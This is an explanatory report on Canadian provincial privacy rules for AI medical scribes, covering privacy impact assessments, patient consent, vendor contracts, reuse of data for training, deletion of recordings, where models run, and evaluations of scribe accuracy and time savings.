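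An accurate assessment can become wrong when the product changes. Some AI scribes that began by drafting notes now also generate prescriptions and bring diagnostic images into the record. British Columbia's commissioner calls this kind of expansion "function creep" and tells clinics to watch for it (OIPC BC, 2026). In Alberta, a custodian must file an amendment to the PIA before making a change that affects how it collects, uses or discloses health information.

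The commissioner's examples of changes that need more than a notice include moving a record system from the clinic's own computers to the cloud, adding a module and adding a doctor to the group. A new clinic address needs only a notice, and a new cleaning company needs no notice.

The examples do not include switching to a new language model, which vendors may do several times a year. If the replacement runs in the same place under the same terms and does the same job, an amendment is probably unnecessary, though the clinic should recheck the accuracy of its notes. If the new model runs in another country, keeps prompts for longer or starts suggesting diagnoses, the clinic should file an amendment. It can only do so if the vendor tells it about the change, which is a reason to require notice in the contract. The Ontario Medical Association (OMA) advises doctors to get an annual compliance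 report from each vendor and to check new features and changed terms.

According to the physiotherapists' college, the 2026 rules require clinic custodians who already share a record system to submit a PIA within two years.

### Ontario, British Columbia and Quebec

The other large provinces rely on custodians to assess themselves. They do not ask for a copy of every assessment, so a hospital or clinic usually does not have to wait for an official reply.

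| Province and holder | Who must prepare a PIA | Who must file it | When work may start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta custodians | All, for any new or changed system that handles identifiable health information | All | After filing |
| Ontario custodians | No general duty under PHIPA, but the commissioner expects a PIA where appropriate | No routine filing | When the custodian is satisfied that it complies |
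| British Columbia public bodies, including most hospitals | All, for new initiatives and significant changes | Only for certain programs, such as some that link data | After the PIA, in ordinary cases |
| British Columbia private clinics | No statutory duty | None | When the clinic is satisfied that it complies |
| Quebec health bodies and private firms | All, when they buy, develop or overhaul a system that handles personal information | No routine filing | After the PIA |

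Since July 2025, Ontario's public-sector privacy act has required provincial institutions, including hospitals, to prepare PIAs. However, PHIPA generally governs patient information in place of that act. A hospital that buys an AI tool to sort job applications therefore has a statutory duty to assess it, while the duty to assess an AI scribe comes mainly from the commissioner's expectations and PHIPA's general requirement to protect information. PHIPA's regulation also requires assessments from some companies that connect custodians to one another electronically, but an ordinary scribe vendor is unlikely to be one of them.

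Ontario's commissioner published its guidance on AI scribes on 28 January 2026, according to DWW's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians*. Mondaq reports that the guidance refers custodians to lists of vetted vendors, including those of the Ontario AI Scribe Program. A small clinic can start from such a list but remains responsible for its own use of the tool.

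British Columbia's assessment duties, like its location rules, differ for public bodies and private clinics. Public bodies must assess new projects, and some screen them first. For instance, the College of New Caledonia's *Privacy Impact Assessments* tells staff to begin with a questionnaire that determines the level of risk. A private clinic can use the checklist in OIPC BC's scribe guidance to assess itself. The commissioner also wants clinics to assess the risks of sending data across borders.

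Quebec requires a privacy impact assessment for a new system and another for sending information out of the province, so a Montreal hospital that buys an AI scribe whose model runs in Virginia has to cover both. The hospital does this work itself, so how quickly it finishes depends on its own staff. The Commission d'accès à l'information may examine the assessments later.

The same is true of the security risk analysis that HIPAA requires, which American hospitals keep in their own files.

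### Whether the process delays useful tools

Alberta Health Services warned technology developers that getting a PIA accepted could take up to 12 months, depending on volume and on how complete the submission was. That seems to support clinicians who want relief from paperwork and see the PIA as another obstacle. However, the warning is undated and probably describes the old process, because it refers to "acceptance", which ended in October 2024.

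The commissioner's office still gave the same figure in August 2026, blaming its backlog and limited staff. That figure may also be out of date, because the office's page still refers to a privacy statute that Alberta replaced in June 2025. Neither source gives an average. A clinic with one of Infoway's one-year licences could lose most or all of the licence term while waiting for the reply.

The office replies that it has changed the process to shorten the wait. It now sorts files by risk and no longer follows up on missing information in every case, so it can spend more time on the difficult ones. Its business plan reports a significant increase in the number of health PIAs it closed, but gives no figure. The count includes files that staff closed as incomplete, so the increase does not show how many clinics received useful comments.

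The provincial government adds that a PIA can reveal a serious problem early enough for the custodian to choose another product, which may save time and money.

The 12 months do not legally delay a launch, since a clinic may begin after filing. The clinic must still write the assessment first, which is a burden for three doctors with no privacy staff. The commissioner's office published a template for public bodies in March 2026, but custodians still have to follow a 2010 guide, written long before language models were available to doctors. The scribe guidance fills part of that gap. Hospitals may lose more time if their own policies make them wait for the closing letter, but they can change those policies.

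The backlog may do more harm to privacy than to the speed of adoption. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, could record 4,400 visits before the office sent its comments. If the office then found that the vendor was keeping audio it should have deleted, the clinic would have a year of recordings to deal with. McLeod has also asked for the power to impose administrative fines, which Bill 11 did not provide.

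Neither side has published figures on how many useful tools the process has delayed or how many bad arrangements it has prevented. The office plans to develop performance measures for its PIA reviews. Reply times for each risk level, with incomplete files counted separately, would show whether the 2024 changes are working. Until those figures are available, a clinic with an unusual or high-risk tool has good reason to contact the office before signing a contract, while it can still change vendors cheaply.

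## Consent, vendor contracts and reuse of patient data

Alberta's Health Information Act (HIA) lets a custodian collect identifiable health information only for purposes the law authorises, so if a clinic lacks authority to record a visit with an AI scribe, the patient's consent does not provide it. Consent has a larger role in Ontario and British Columbia. In all three provinces, the clinic also needs a contract that limits the scribe company and its model vendor to using patient data for the clinic's purposes.

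### Authority comes before consent

Section 27 of the HIA lists the purposes for which a custodian may use identifiable information, including providing care, training health professionals, obtaining payment and internal management such as quality improvement. Section 20 lets the custodian collect what those purposes require. The College of Physiotherapists of Alberta calls the HIA "authority-based legislation". Its members no longer need consent for every collection, use and disclosure, as they did under the private-sector act, but they must tell patients why they are collecting information and under what authority.

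If a clinic leaves a purpose out of that notice, it cannot later use the information for that purpose without asking the patient. So a clinic that expects to check a sample of transcripts for quality should list internal management as a purpose from the start.

Sources disagree about whether consent can make a use lawful when the Act does not authorise it. The college tells physiotherapists to get consent for such uses, which implies that it can. BLG reads the Act more strictly and concludes that consent cannot justify training a model on identifiable information. The text fits BLG's reading better, because the consent form that the college describes comes from section 34, which concerns disclosure to someone else. A clinic that relies on signed forms for a use not listed in section 27 takes a considerable risk.

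Private clinics in Alberta may also have to comply with federal privacy law. According to CPSA's *Health Information Act Background Information* (2024), the HIA is not "substantially similar" to PIPEDA because it is not based on consent, and PIPEDA has applied to private health care in the province since 2004. Alberta's private-sector act does displace PIPEDA, but it is a separate statute from the HIA. A family doctor may therefore need both authority under the HIA and consent under PIPEDA for the same recording. CPSA notes that other provinces' health privacy laws let custodians obtain consent by implication or through a notice, and that most use a notice. A poster that mentions only "electronic records" would be weak evidence that patients had agreed to an audio recording.

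Ontario's PHIPA limits custodians to the information they need for their purpose. For an AI scribe, this means recording no more than necessary and choosing a less intrusive method where one would work. For example, a doctor could pause the recording while a patient takes a call from an employer.

Under British Columbia's private-sector act, the test is whether a reasonable person would consider the collection appropriate in the circumstances. According to BLG, a clinic must also show that no less intrusive alternative would achieve the same objective. One alternative is dictation, in which the doctor summarises the visit aloud after the patient leaves, so the software never records the patient speaking. A clinic that wants to record the whole conversation should be able to explain why dictation isn't good enough, perhaps because doctors forget details by the end of the day.

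BLG considers Alberta's test the strictest. The difference matters most when a vendor wants to use patient data for an additional purpose. If that purpose is reasonable, a patient in Vancouver might validly agree to let a scribe company use a transcript for it, but on BLG's reading a patient in Calgary could not.

### Consent to the recording

The Ontario and British Columbia commissioners published their AI scribe guidance together on 28 January 2026. BC OIPC's *OIPC releases guidance on protecting patient privacy when using AI scribes* (2026) reports that the British Columbia office first consulted its counterparts elsewhere in Canada.

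Ontario's privacy commissioner takes the view that, for AI scribes, "consent of individuals would generally be required", as BLG quotes it. This departs from ordinary practice in the province, where custodians do not normally ask patients for permission before adopting a new technology, such as a new hospital record system. Patients must understand that the clinician will use AI to record the visit, what information the tool collects, that outside vendors are involved, and the main risks and benefits. The word "generally" allows exceptions, such as an emergency in which the patient cannot answer.

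In British Columbia, clinics must get consent before using an AI scribe in almost all clinical situations. They must explain what the tool is, what it records, how the clinic will use the information and what the privacy risks are. The explanation has to cover other people in the room, such as a daughter interpreting for her father. Patients must have a real choice, and they have little choice if refusing means waiting three weeks for another appointment. BC OIPC emphasises that they may also withdraw consent, so a clinic needs a way to stop the recording partway through a visit and a doctor who is ready to take notes by hand.

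The British Columbia guidance covers only private clinics and other providers outside public bodies. In January the office was still preparing separate guidance for hospitals and health authorities under the public-sector act. That act relies mainly on necessity and notice. A hospital may collect information it needs for a program, and must tell the patient the purpose, the legal authority and whom to contact with questions. A patient who sees the same specialist at a private office and at a hospital may therefore get a choice about the scribe at the office but only a notice at the hospital.

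Alberta's consent rule comes from an older concern about hidden equipment. The HIA requires written consent before a custodian collects health information with a device the patient may not be able to see. BLG accepts that a clinic could comply by keeping the device in plain view, but recommends asking for consent anyway. CPSA has also advised doctors since 2023 to get consent for AI note-taking. A tablet on the desk may satisfy the rule, but the rule is harder to satisfy in telephone and video appointments because the patient cannot see the software. Getting written consent before the first virtual visit is safer.

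A clinic operating in several provinces can use a single script. BLG suggests that custodians everywhere give the explanation that Ontario and British Columbia call for, and that clinicians who get oral consent in those two provinces record it in the chart. Alberta clinics should also get a signature or a verifiable electronic form. Alberta now accepts verbal consent to some disclosures, but only if the custodian's privacy program provides for it and the custodian verifies who is speaking and keeps a record for ten years. This change applies to disclosure and does not relax the written-consent rule for hidden devices.

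### Alberta's 2026 rules on automated systems

Alberta added rules on AI to the HIA through Bill 11. The government tabled the bill on 24 November 2025 and it received royal assent on 11 December, according to the Government of Alberta's *Supporting a world-class health care system*. The cabinet then brought it into force in stages, including the June and July changes to the HIA. The government's *Orders in Council* (2026) for 11 June set dates of 2 July and 1 October for some provisions, and a government list from the following week added 1 September for others.

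The first-reading text of Alberta's *Health Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2025) defines an automated system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers". The techniques it lists include neural networks, regression analysis and rules-based systems, and the list ends with "another technique". The definition would cover an old drug-interaction alert that follows fixed rules as well as a language model.

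It is less clear that the definition covers a scribe that only drafts notes. A scribe selects which of the patient's remarks go in the note, and a doctor who signs the draft has relied on that selection, although a vendor could argue that typing up a conversation involves no judgment. The College of Physiotherapists of Alberta's *Health Information Act Policies and Procedures for Alberta Physiotherapist Custodians*, last updated on 24 June 2026, gives an AI scribe as its first example of an automated system. Alberta clinics should assume that the rules apply.

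Bill 11 attached three main conditions to the use of health information in automated systems. Custodians must notify patients if they intend to put their information into one. They must also keep logs for a year, which patients can request. Finally, the use is subject to regulations, so the cabinet can tighten or loosen the conditions without new legislation.

The notice requirement is the easiest to meet. The College of Physiotherapists of Alberta tells members to put this notice in the collection notice they display publicly, alongside the purposes, the legal authority, a contact person and how the clinic protects confidentiality. Its sample wording leaves blanks for the system's name and purpose. For an AI scribe, the clinic might enter the product's name and "drafting notes of your visits". If the same product later starts suggesting diagnoses, that wording will no longer be accurate.

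OIPC Alberta's summary of the Act in force does not match the bill exactly on logs. It lists a patient's right to request logs of who accessed or used their information through the provincial electronic record or as shared health information, but it does not list a separate log for automated systems. A clinic should check the current wording of the Act before deciding that its scribe software needs no log. Keeping one takes little work in any case, since the clinic only has to record the patient, date, tool and staff member, and the software probably stores all four already.

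#### The missing patient rights

Commissioner McLeod pointed out the lack of matching patient rights before the bill passed. The OIPC of Alberta reports that McLeod sent the government 31 recommendations in October 2025 and wrote to two ministers after the bill appeared.

McLeod's proposals for the public sector included a right to know when an organisation uses AI and a right to object to automated profiling or decision-making (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2025). Mondaq's *Alberta OIPC issues report regarding responsible AI governance* adds that McLeod wanted any AI provisions in the HIA to follow the same high-level recommendations as the province's other privacy laws. The notice requirement partly provides a right to know, but Bill 11 has no equivalent to the right to object.

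The government accepted several of the 31 recommendations. Ministry representatives told McLeod that regulations would address most of the rest and that the ministry would work with the commissioner's office to draft them. McLeod replied that the legislature should write privacy rights into the Act itself, to give patients and custodians certainty. That argument has some force, because a cabinet can repeal a regulation quickly. But AI tools change faster than legislatures amend health statutes, and regulations can keep up with them.

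Alberta's cabinet made a Health Information Amendment Regulation on 11 June 2026. In October, OIPC Alberta's summary of patients' rights still included no right to object to an automated system or to have a person reconsider its output, and nothing like Quebec's right to an explanation of automated decisions. Patients can ask to see and correct their records, and can complain to the commissioner. Custodians must also consider patients' expressed wishes about how much of their information to disclose. A patient could therefore ask a clinic not to send a transcript to an AI company, but the clinic would only have to consider the request.

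### What the vendor agreement must contain

As an information manager, a scribe company is also the custodian's affiliate, so Alberta law attributes the company's actions to the custodian. Section 7.2 of the Health Information Regulation governs the contract between them. In the form that applied before the June 2026 amendments, it required the agreement to set out nine things:

1. the agreement's objectives and guiding principles;
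2. whether the vendor may collect health information from other custodians or people, and if so, what and why;
3. whether the vendor may use the custodian's information, and for what purpose;
4. whether the vendor may disclose it, and for what purpose;
5. how the vendor answers patients' requests to see their information, or refers them to the custodian;
6. how it handles or refers requests for corrections;
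7. how it protects, manages, returns or destroys the information;
8. how it handles or refers patients' wishes about disclosure;
9. how the agreement can end.

The physiotherapists' college, which wrote after the amendments, adds specified safeguards to its terms on control, monitoring and remedies. It is prudent for a contract to cover both lists, and a contract with an out-of-province vendor also needs the section 8(4) terms.

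For a scribe, items 3 and 4 matter most. A good clause permits the vendor to use recordings and transcripts only to produce notes for the clinic, and allows disclosure only to subcontractors named in the contract. Under the college's checklist, a vendor could use only the minimum information necessary to provide the service or fix a support problem, and could not keep the information once the problem is solved.

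A vendor can disclaim ownership of a clinic's data, as the college's checklist asks, and still take a licence in another clause to analyse the same transcripts. Clinics should not rely on a promise that they "own" their data, and should strike out the licence clause.

Ontario has no equivalent list for ordinary scribe vendors. A vendor that acts as the custodian's agent must tell the custodian at the first reasonable opportunity about a loss, theft or unauthorised use. An electronic service provider may use the information only as the service requires, and must bind its staff to that limit before giving them access. The Ontario commissioner expects custodians to fill the gaps with detailed contracts covering use, security, breach reporting and audit rights. Alberta's nine items would be a reasonable model for a small Ontario clinic.

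#### How a model vendor's terms compare

The clinic negotiates with the scribe company, which accepts the model vendor's terms and usually has little power to change them. The table compares Alberta's and Ontario's requirements and the college's checklist with OpenAI's and Microsoft's documented practice and the terms that large cloud vendors generally offer.

| Subject | What the custodian needs | What the model vendor usually offers |
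|---|---|---|
| Retention | Return or destruction on request, with proof, and advance notice of even temporary storage outside Alberta | OpenAI may keep prompts and replies in an abuse log for up to 30 days and cached data for up to 24 hours |
| Abuse review | Access only for people who need the information to provide the service | Microsoft's software, then its employees, may review samples of flagged text |
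| Subcontractors | The custodian's authorisation for each one | A published list, with notice of changes and a chance to object |
| Breach notice | As soon as practicable in Alberta, and at the first reasonable opportunity in Ontario | Notice without undue delay once the vendor knows |
| Audit | Power to monitor compliance, including reasonable access to facilities | Reports from independent auditors |

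Retention is the easiest mismatch to fix. OpenAI's Zero Data Retention and Microsoft's option to turn off storage and human review remove most of the retention a clinic would otherwise have to follow up on. The scribe company has to apply for these settings, so the clinic should ask for written confirmation that the vendor approved the application and that it covers the model the product uses. These settings don't remove the caches, and under the college's wording the scribe company should disclose any that are outside Alberta.

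Abuse review is a bigger problem for clinics than for most customers. Monitoring software scans for text about drugs, violence, sexual abuse and self-harm, all of which doctors discuss with patients. A psychiatric note may be more likely than a marketing email to be read by a reviewer. Vendors also do these reviews for their own purpose, to police their platforms. Under Ontario's rule, a service provider would have to argue that the reviews are necessary to the service. A custodian has no reason to test that argument if it can have the feature turned off.

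The college expects an information manager to share information only with parties the custodian has authorised, but a cloud vendor with thousands of customers cannot wait for each of them to approve a new support contractor. Customers who object can usually do little more than leave. A workable compromise is for the clinic to approve the current list of subcontractors in the contract, and for the scribe company to pass on every notice of change early enough for the clinic to end the agreement before the change takes effect. The scribe company should also accept responsibility for its subcontractors' actions.

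A custodian in Alberta must assess the risk of harm from a breach and, if there is one, notify the patient, the commissioner and the minister as soon as practicable. But notice of a breach at the model vendor passes through the scribe company before it reaches the clinic. If both companies' contracts require notice only "without undue delay," it could take weeks to arrive. A fixed limit, such as 48 hours from the time the scribe company learns of the breach, avoids disputes over what that phrase means.

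The contract should also require the vendor to include technical details in its breach notice. Alberta does not require notification if the custodian can show that encryption kept the information unreadable to anyone unauthorised, and only the vendor will have that evidence.

In the Ontario hepatology case, the hospital had no agreement with Otter.ai, so it had no contractual right to insist that the company delete the recording. For the same reason, a vendor contract should set out what happens to patient information when the contract ends. The college's checklist requires the vendor to stop using the information, return or destroy it, and prove that it has done so.

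Section 107 of Alberta's HIA sets penalties for breaking an information manager agreement and prohibits anyone from knowingly using identifiable health information to market a service commercially unless the patient has specifically consented to that use. Telephone numbers and email addresses count as health information, so a scribe company that sent advertisements to a clinic's patients without that consent would risk prosecution even if its contract allowed it.

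### Why vendors can rarely train on patient data

Scribe vendors have good commercial reasons to want transcripts, since they may be building their own speech recognition or note-writing models. A model trained on thousands of real visits would learn how doctors phrase a knee examination and which abbreviations they prefer. Model vendors have promised not to train on data without permission, so the scribe vendor is the company most likely to want it.

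Provincial rules tightly restrict how vendors can reuse patient data. BLG summarises Alberta's position as forbidding training on identifiable information, even with consent. In Ontario, reuse requires valid consent, or de-identification that reduces the risk of re-identification to "very low". In British Columbia, reuse without consent has to be reasonable and specifically authorised by law. A scribe vendor could in theory ask Ontario patients for consent to reuse, but it would have to do so separately from consent to the recording, since a patient who agrees to be recorded for an accurate chart has not agreed to help build a product.

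Training also conflicts with the duty to return or destroy information. Each passage of training text slightly changes a model's weights, its millions or billions of numerical settings. A vendor can delete a transcript afterwards, but it cannot easily find and remove the transcript's effect on the weights. Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, so the patient's information may still be recoverable. A vendor that has trained on a clinic's transcripts cannot honestly certify that it has destroyed everything when the contract ends.

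#### De-identified data and research

De-identification is the main route to reusing patient text. Alberta custodians may use non-identifying information for any purpose, so the definition of "non-identifying" matters a great deal. Under the HIA, information is non-identifying if the patient's identity can't be readily ascertained from it. McLeod urged the government to adopt the stronger definition in the Protection of Privacy Act, along with that Act's process for ensuring that nobody can reverse the de-identification. The commissioner's concern applies to transcripts, which can identify a patient even without a name.

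The HIA puts some limits on who can de-identify patient information. Bill 11's definition of an information manager includes a company that strips or encodes identifiable information "in accordance with the regulations" to make it non-identifying. A scribe vendor that de-identifies transcripts is therefore acting as the custodian's information manager and needs the custodian's authority. Many standard contracts grant that authority in a single sentence. A clinic that does not want its patients' conversations in a training set should delete that sentence, because a ban on training with "personal" or "identifiable" information would not cover the de-identified data.

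Voice recordings almost never pass these tests. Speaker recognition software converts a few seconds of speech into numbers that reflect the speaker's vocal tract and speech habits, then compares them with numbers from another recording. Anyone with a sample of the same voice, such as a voicemail greeting or an online video, could look for a match. Developers can replace the voice with a synthetic one, but accent, rhythm and word choice may survive, and heavy disguise removes the detail that makes the recording useful for training speech recognition. According to BLG, Ontario's commissioner considers that audio almost never reaches "very low" risk, and British Columbia's commissioner considers that voice data usually remains personal information even after de-identification.

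Patient data can still be used for formal research. In Alberta, a research ethics board must review the protocol and may recommend that the researcher get patients' consent. The researcher then signs an agreement with the custodian that restricts the information to that protocol and lets the custodian inspect the researcher's premises. A university team building a better scribe for rural clinics could follow this route, and so, in principle, could a company. However, custodians can refuse to take part, and the process takes far more work than adding a sentence to the terms of service, which is presumably why vendors prefer to rely on their terms.

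### When to delete recordings

The commissioners of Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia want clinics to keep little beyond the finished note. Ontario's commissioner recommends deleting the recording and transcript once a clinician has checked and stored the summary. Alberta's commissioner takes the same position because the HIA limits custodians to essential information. British Columbia's commissioner wants voice recordings deleted after transcription unless the clinic has a clear reason to keep them, and allows limited retention where clinical decisions require it.

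These rules tie deletion to the doctor's review, so if a doctor signs notes on Friday, Monday's transcripts stay on the system all week. A clinic can set a limit, say 72 hours, after which the software deletes the recording and the doctor writes any unfinished note from memory. The clinic should then make sure that its vendors delete their copies too. If the scribe company uses a model under default settings, the model vendor's abuse log may keep the text for another month even if the clinic's copy is deleted on the day of the visit.

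Alberta physiotherapists must keep patient records for at least ten years after the last visit, and longer for children. A clinic that treats recordings as part of the chart may have to keep them that long. The college also recognises "transitory" records, such as working materials that staff use to prepare the official record, and a scribe's audio and transcript fit that description well. Before recording anyone, the clinic should have a policy that classifies them as transitory and provides for a log of destroyed records.

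There is a reasonable case for keeping recordings longer, because scribes sometimes invent details. If a patient disputes an allergy or a remark about drinking, the recording would show whether the note matches what was said. Without it, the patient has only their word against a signed note. Alberta patients may ask for corrections, but custodians don't have to change a professional opinion, and a clinic might call a disputed sentence an opinion. Recordings would also help a clinic measure how often its scribe makes mistakes.

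The commissioners give more weight to what a breach would expose. Clinics can partly address the accuracy concern by having the doctor check the note while the visit is fresh in memory and by letting patients read it before they leave. Patients in Alberta have a right to request access to a recording while it exists, as they do with any record containing their health information. A clinic that receives such a request should suspend automatic deletion for that visit, including at the scribe company, until it has replied.

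## Choosing where the model runs

A hospital or clinic must also decide whose computers will run the model. It can use the vendor's American or global service, the Canadian region of a large cloud company, a Canadian-owned host, or its own hardware with an open-weight model. The weights of such models are published, so anyone with suitable processors can run a copy. Most provinces allow all four options with conditions, so the choice depends largely on model quality, cost and how much technical work the organisation can do.

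| Option | Where the transcript goes | Models | Cost | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's US or global service | Possibly abroad with every request | The newest | Low price per request, no hardware | Assessment, vendor agreement and the province's terms for sending data away |
| Canadian region of a large cloud | Stays in Canada only if the model and the settings allow it | Often older ones | Low price per request, sometimes with a regional surcharge | The same, though some duties fall away if data stays in the province |
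| Canadian-owned host | A Canadian company's machines | Mostly open-weight | Rented processors, plus staff to run the model | Assessment and vendor agreement |
| Hospital hardware | Stays on the hospital's network | Open-weight models that fit the hardware | Purchase, plus staff | Assessment, but no agreement with a model vendor |

Of the three options that involve an outside company, a Canadian-owned host offers the best protection from US court orders. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models only through their own services and a few very large clouds, so a smaller host usually has to offer open-weight models. The hospital gets much the same models it could run itself, and pays the host to own and operate the processors.

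### Which models run in Canada

It is hard to get the newest models with a guarantee that inference stays in Canada.

| Service | Text models with inference in Canada | Models a Canadian customer can use without that guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API (November 2026) | None promised | Current models, with storage in Canada |
| Microsoft Azure, pay-per-use (June 2026) | GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 |
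| Amazon Bedrock (November 2026) | Claude 5.5 models, if AWS confirms that routing stays in Canada | Claude 5.5 models and Claude Fable 5.1 |

Azure's global deployments may send text abroad. A regional deployment processes it in the region the customer chose, and a data zone deployment processes it anywhere in a larger area. According to Microsoft, its data zones in June 2026 were the United States and the European Union. In July, Microsoft released GPT-5.6 through global and data zone deployments and added a zone for Asia-Pacific.

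A scribe also needs a speech recognition model. Microsoft's June list had no pay-per-use regional option in Canada for OpenAI's speech models, and Canadian customers could reach them only through global routing. A clinic could therefore have GPT-4o write its notes in Canada while the audio, which is more sensitive, went abroad.

Microsoft also sells reserved capacity, which customers pay for whether or not they use it. For strict Canadian residency, a February 2026 answer on Microsoft's support forum (Microsoft Q&A, 2026) recommends regional pay-per-use or regional reserved capacity, with no global routing or data zones. A hospital that wants a newer OpenAI model in Canada should ask Microsoft which ones it can reserve there, and should ask about each product separately. Microsoft says Canadian customers of one of its tools, which adds prompts to business software, get GPT-4.1 mini from another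 region, even though Azure offers that model in Canada.

AWS's position is less clear. Bedrock, its service for ready-made models, can process requests in a single region, across a geography such as Canada, or worldwide. AWS's *Regional availability by models* shows that customers in its two Canadian regions can use Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1 with geographic or global routing, but not in a single region. AWS promises that geographic routing keeps prompts and replies inside the geography, which suggests that a hospital could run a current Claude model wholly in Canada.

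A region can belong to more than one geography, and the list doesn't show which one applies to each model. According to AWS's *Accelerate generative AI innovation in Canada with Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference*, when AWS brought the older Claude 4.5 models to Canadian customers, it routed requests from its Canada (Central) region to US or worldwide destinations. A prefix in the model's identifier shows the geography. If the prefix is "us", American data centres may process the transcript, and a hospital that needs Canadian processing should get AWS to confirm in writing that a Canadian equivalent exists.

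Even Canadian routing would not guarantee that data stays in Alberta. A request that starts in AWS's Calgary region could move to its other Canadian region, and the custodian would then need Alberta's out-of-province agreement. A hospital that prefers Google's Gemini should ask Google the same questions about the exact model it plans to use.

### Alberta's own scribe

Alberta built an AI scribe, which staff call Jenkins, instead of buying one. Mike Weldon, an emergency physician in Red Deer, created the first version, and Alberta Health Services (AHS) refined it with the University of Alberta, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Alberta creates its own AI-powered scribe* (2024).

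*Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and an open-source version that other organisations can adapt. The pilot ran on Snowflake, an American company's data platform that AHS already had. It used WhisperX for speech recognition and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and physicians copied the finished notes into the patient's record themselves.

Vaid and colleagues report that all audio and text stayed within the AHS firewall. They call the infrastructure "on-premises", but they also say GPT-4o ran in a private cloud provided by Snowflake, and they do not name its region. A firewall controls who can reach the data, but the processors behind it can be anywhere. *The AI procurement question hiding in your doctor’s office* (Friesen, 2026) reports that Jenkins had moved to GPT-5 by June 2026. GPT-5 was not among the models that Microsoft offered with pay-per-use regional processing in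 Canada that month. Snowflake may have another arrangement, but AHS would do well to publish where the model runs.

Between November 2024 and July 2025, 198 emergency physicians used the tool for 22,148 sessions at 105 facilities, and monthly use grew from 680 sessions to 5,530. AHS then approved an expansion to 850 physicians. Friesen reports almost 1,000 users across 12 specialties and more than 80,000 sessions by June 2026.

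The evidence that it saves time is weaker. Friesen reports a productivity gain of roughly 20 per cent per shift in the emergency pilot. Snowflake's *Gen AI in Action* reports that physicians saw 10 to 15 per cent more patients per hour, but that figure came from a handful of users during the proof of concept, and Snowflake was advertising its product. Neither account describes a comparison group.

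Vaid and colleagues measured use and cost. They left the quality of notes and the time it takes to write them to a formal evaluation of the expanded rollout. The team also has a grant from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to build software that checks notes against transcripts and to create an open benchmark for scribes.

### Infoway's program and Ontario's list

Canada Health Infoway left the hosting to commercial vendors. It approved a list of scribe companies, and primary care clinicians chose among them for a free one-year licence. An independent evaluation covered 12,019 clinicians who enrolled between June 2025 and February 2026 (Canada Health Infoway, 2026). By February, more than 7,400 were using a scribe at least ten times a month, and they recorded 1.22 million visits that month.

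After six months, clinicians who answered the surveys reported saving an average of 1.11 hours a week during working hours and nearly an hour outside them. They completed nearly 75 per cent of notes on the same day, up from 55.9 per cent. Clinicians estimated the time savings themselves, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond.

Other estimates vary widely. Heidi reported saving 13 minutes per visit in five pilots with 333 clinicians, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). For a doctor who sees 100 patients a week, that would be almost 22 hours a week, about ten times what Infoway's clinicians reported. In an April memo, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, put the savings in more rigorous studies at 7 to 22 minutes a day. It also cited an American medical group of more than 7,000 physicians where scribes saved 15,700 hours in a year,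 or only about two hours per physician. Infoway's figure of about two hours a week is at the high end of the independent evidence, and a hospital should not base a budget on Heidi's.

Ontario also approved commercial products through its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, which set up a list of 20 vendors in April 2025. Hospitals and doctors can buy from these vendors or others. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found serious weaknesses in how the agency chose the vendors.

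Each vendor had received the same two simulated recordings of medical visits and submitted the notes its product wrote. All 20 approved products made mistakes:

- 9 fabricated information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses;
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed;
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings.

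These results come from only two recordings, so they are a poor guide to how often each product makes mistakes in practice. They may also make the products look better than they are, because vendors produced the notes offline and could have run the recordings several times.

Accuracy counted for only 4 per cent of the marks, while a company's presence in Ontario counted for 30 per cent. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero for both accuracy and security and still passed.

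The agency also accepted vendors' word that they processed and stored data in Canada, without asking for evidence. Eleven of the 20 had submitted no outside security audit or certification, and five had submitted no privacy or threat assessment. Physicians who use scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on vendors mattered more than the fabricated notes that dominated the headlines. A doctor can catch an invented symptom by reading the note, but can't tell that way whether the transcript was sent to Virginia. An Ontario clinic that needs Canadian processing should ask which region and deployment type each model uses, even if the vendor is on the list.

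In August 2026, a C.D. Howe Institute communiqué treated the errors as a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. It called clarity on data residency essential as use expands.

### Small models on a hospital's own computers

Wang and colleagues at the University of Calgary tested whether models small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware have enough medical knowledge to help in emergency departments. They screened about 50 open models and chose 17, nine general and eight trained on medical text. They intended to include only models with up to 8 billion parameters (weights), but two had about 9 billion.

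Wang and colleagues used quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, to reduce the models' memory needs, then tested the models on four sets of tasks. MedMCQA and MedQA are multiple-choice medical exam questions with four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. PubMedQA tests whether a model can tell if a research abstract supports a conclusion. The fourth set uses medical abstracts to test whether a model can summarise research.

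| Model | Type | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | General | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | General | 58% | 60% | 75% |
| Medical-Llama-3-8B | Medical | 54% | 57% | 74% |
| GPT-J-6B | General | 30% | 26% | 58% |

Microsoft's Phi-3-small scored highest on all three question sets. Wang and colleagues concluded that general models can beat medically trained ones of similar size, so a hospital may not need a specialised model. The scores of the two Llama models support this, although they differ by only a few points.

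The scores are weak evidence of how well the models would draft notes in a hospital. A model that picks the right diagnosis from four options may still leave a drug allergy out of a summary, and none of the tasks used a real patient's record or a recorded conversation. The best accuracy on the abstracts was 34 per cent, but that measure counts exact matches with a reference answer, which is a poor way to judge summaries because two good ones rarely use identical words. The team ran the models on Google's cloud, so the study did not test hospital hardware, and it did not include a large cloud model for comparison. A model that answers 36 per cent of exam questions wrongly should not be advising doctors on diagnosis.

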